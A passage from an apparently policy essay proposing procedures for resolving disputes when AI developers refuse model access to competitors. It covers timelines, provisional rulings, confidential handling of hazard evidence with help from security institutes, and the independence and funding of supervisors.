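| First binding ruling | Day 170 | Day 8, provisional |
| Ruling after a full hearing | Day 170 | Day 30 |

The best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days. If the lag is five months, a free model catches up about three weeks before the ruling on day 170, and the small company gains nothing from winning. Complaining directly to the committee, which the judgment also allows, might save 30 days. The fast procedure would take eight days, or about 5% of a 150-day lead. Arnao and colleagues would treat any core dispute lasting longer than 30 days as a problem unless there is a strong reason, but even 30 days would be a fifth of that lead.

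Two days is enough for the developer to give its reasons, because it should have had them when it refused. If the danger was real, there will probably be a test report or an internal warning from before the refusal. The specialist can compare that document's date with when the sales team learned about the customer's product. The refusal is also hard to justify if the developer's own scanner gives anonymous customers the same help that the developer refused to give the small company.

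By day 8, the specialist could provisionally uphold the refusal, order full access, or order access with the public version's filters until the full hearing. Filtered access would often be best, since the company could use the new model for ordinary programming while the experts examine the riskier functions. If granting access proves to be a mistake, the developer can cut off the API again, though that cannot undo an attack that has already happened. If the security experts saw a plausible route to mass harm, the specialist should leave the riskier functions blocked even if the evidence is weak. Disputes about weights should never go through this fast procedure.

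The specialist needs legal power to issue binding rulings, which the Google committee lacks. An American court could appoint a special master, an official who decides particular matters subject to the judge's review. The 2007 judgment suggests that in Europe the Commission would have to decide for itself, on the specialist's advice, unless a statute created a separate reviewer.

The workload seems manageable. If 20 recipients each brought three disputes a year, and each dispute took five working days, they would take 300 working days a year, somewhat more than one full-time job. A surge of complaints after a popular launch would be harder to handle, so the supervisor would need several trained people on call.

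### Hazard evidence and security expertise

To judge the refusal, the specialist may need to read a report on how testers made the model break into a system or plan work with a pathogen, and such a report is partly a set of instructions. The Google judgment treats everything the committee learns as highly confidential, but lets the committee share it with Google, the court and the plaintiffs, who are the federal government and more than 50 states and territories. Those are far too many offices to receive a report on pathogens, though the number is acceptable for search data.

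A safer arrangement would keep the full report on the developer's or a government laboratory's machines. The competition authority would receive only the conclusion, the testers' confidence in it, and any milder safeguard they think would work. The small company has to be able to answer the case against it, so a lawyer with security clearance could read the evidence on its behalf. The developer should not control what this lawyer sees, since it might remove evidence that weakens the developer's own case.

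Confidentiality can also be too strict. If the Google committee came across a serious danger to the public, the judgment would not let it warn a security agency directly. An AI order should allow such warnings.

Members of the Google committee must be experts in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, data privacy and data security. These skills suit the equal-service tests but don't include virology or breaking into networks, so competition supervisors would need to work with a body such as CAISI or UK AISI.

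The supervisors should ask that body only whether giving this customer this model, with these safeguards, would materially add to what the customer could already do. The competition specialist should judge whether the developer favoured its own scanner. If one body answered both questions, a cautious security agency might overlook favouritism, or a competition authority might dismiss a danger it did not understand.

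Neither institute is an ideal partner. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports and issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic. UK AISI is part of the British government, so an American court cannot require it to answer by day 6. The court's order should therefore name a private laboratory as a substitute. It should also say that if no opinion arrives by the deadline, the company keeps its existing access and gets the new model only with the public filters.

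### Independence and pay

Microsoft paid for its American committee, and Google pays for its own. Direct payment lets the supervised company dispute every invoice. The Google judgment discourages this by requiring Google to prove that a disputed cost is unreasonable. Google normally also has to pay the committee's legal costs for the dispute, even if Google wins.

The two sides still disagreed over salaries in February 2026. According to PYMNTS, the enforcers wanted full-time members paid about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses. The enforcers' position is stronger for AI models, since a part-time member with other clients can hardly promise a ruling in eight days. Arnao and colleagues recommend an annual budget instead of approval for each investigation. A statutory fee on all large developers would go further,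 because no single developer would be paying the people who investigate it. The EU already charges very large online platforms such a fee under its Digital Services Act.

Finding independent experts is harder than paying them. Without the court's permission, a member of the Google committee may not work for Google or a competitor during the job, in the six months before it or in the year after it. "Competitor" includes any company that offers a general chatbot in the United States, so the rule covers most employers of AI engineers. The parties have had to work out how to handle outside work. Under a procedure set out by the U.S. Department of Justice, a person announces the planned job and states that it will not support a search engine, search ads or a chatbot. Each side then has five business days to object, and the objector must prove its case.

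The supervisor of an AI remedy could use the same procedure but should add a ban on holding shares in any developer, because many AI engineers own stock in a former employer. The supervisor should also protect junior staff from pressure. The judgment protects committee members from being forced to testify, but it doesn't mention their employees. In July 2026, the enforcers proposed extending that protection to the employees, and Google sent back changes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). An engineer who might later face a day of questioning by the developer's lawyers has a reason to write a cautious report, so the order should settle the protection for staff before anyone is hired.
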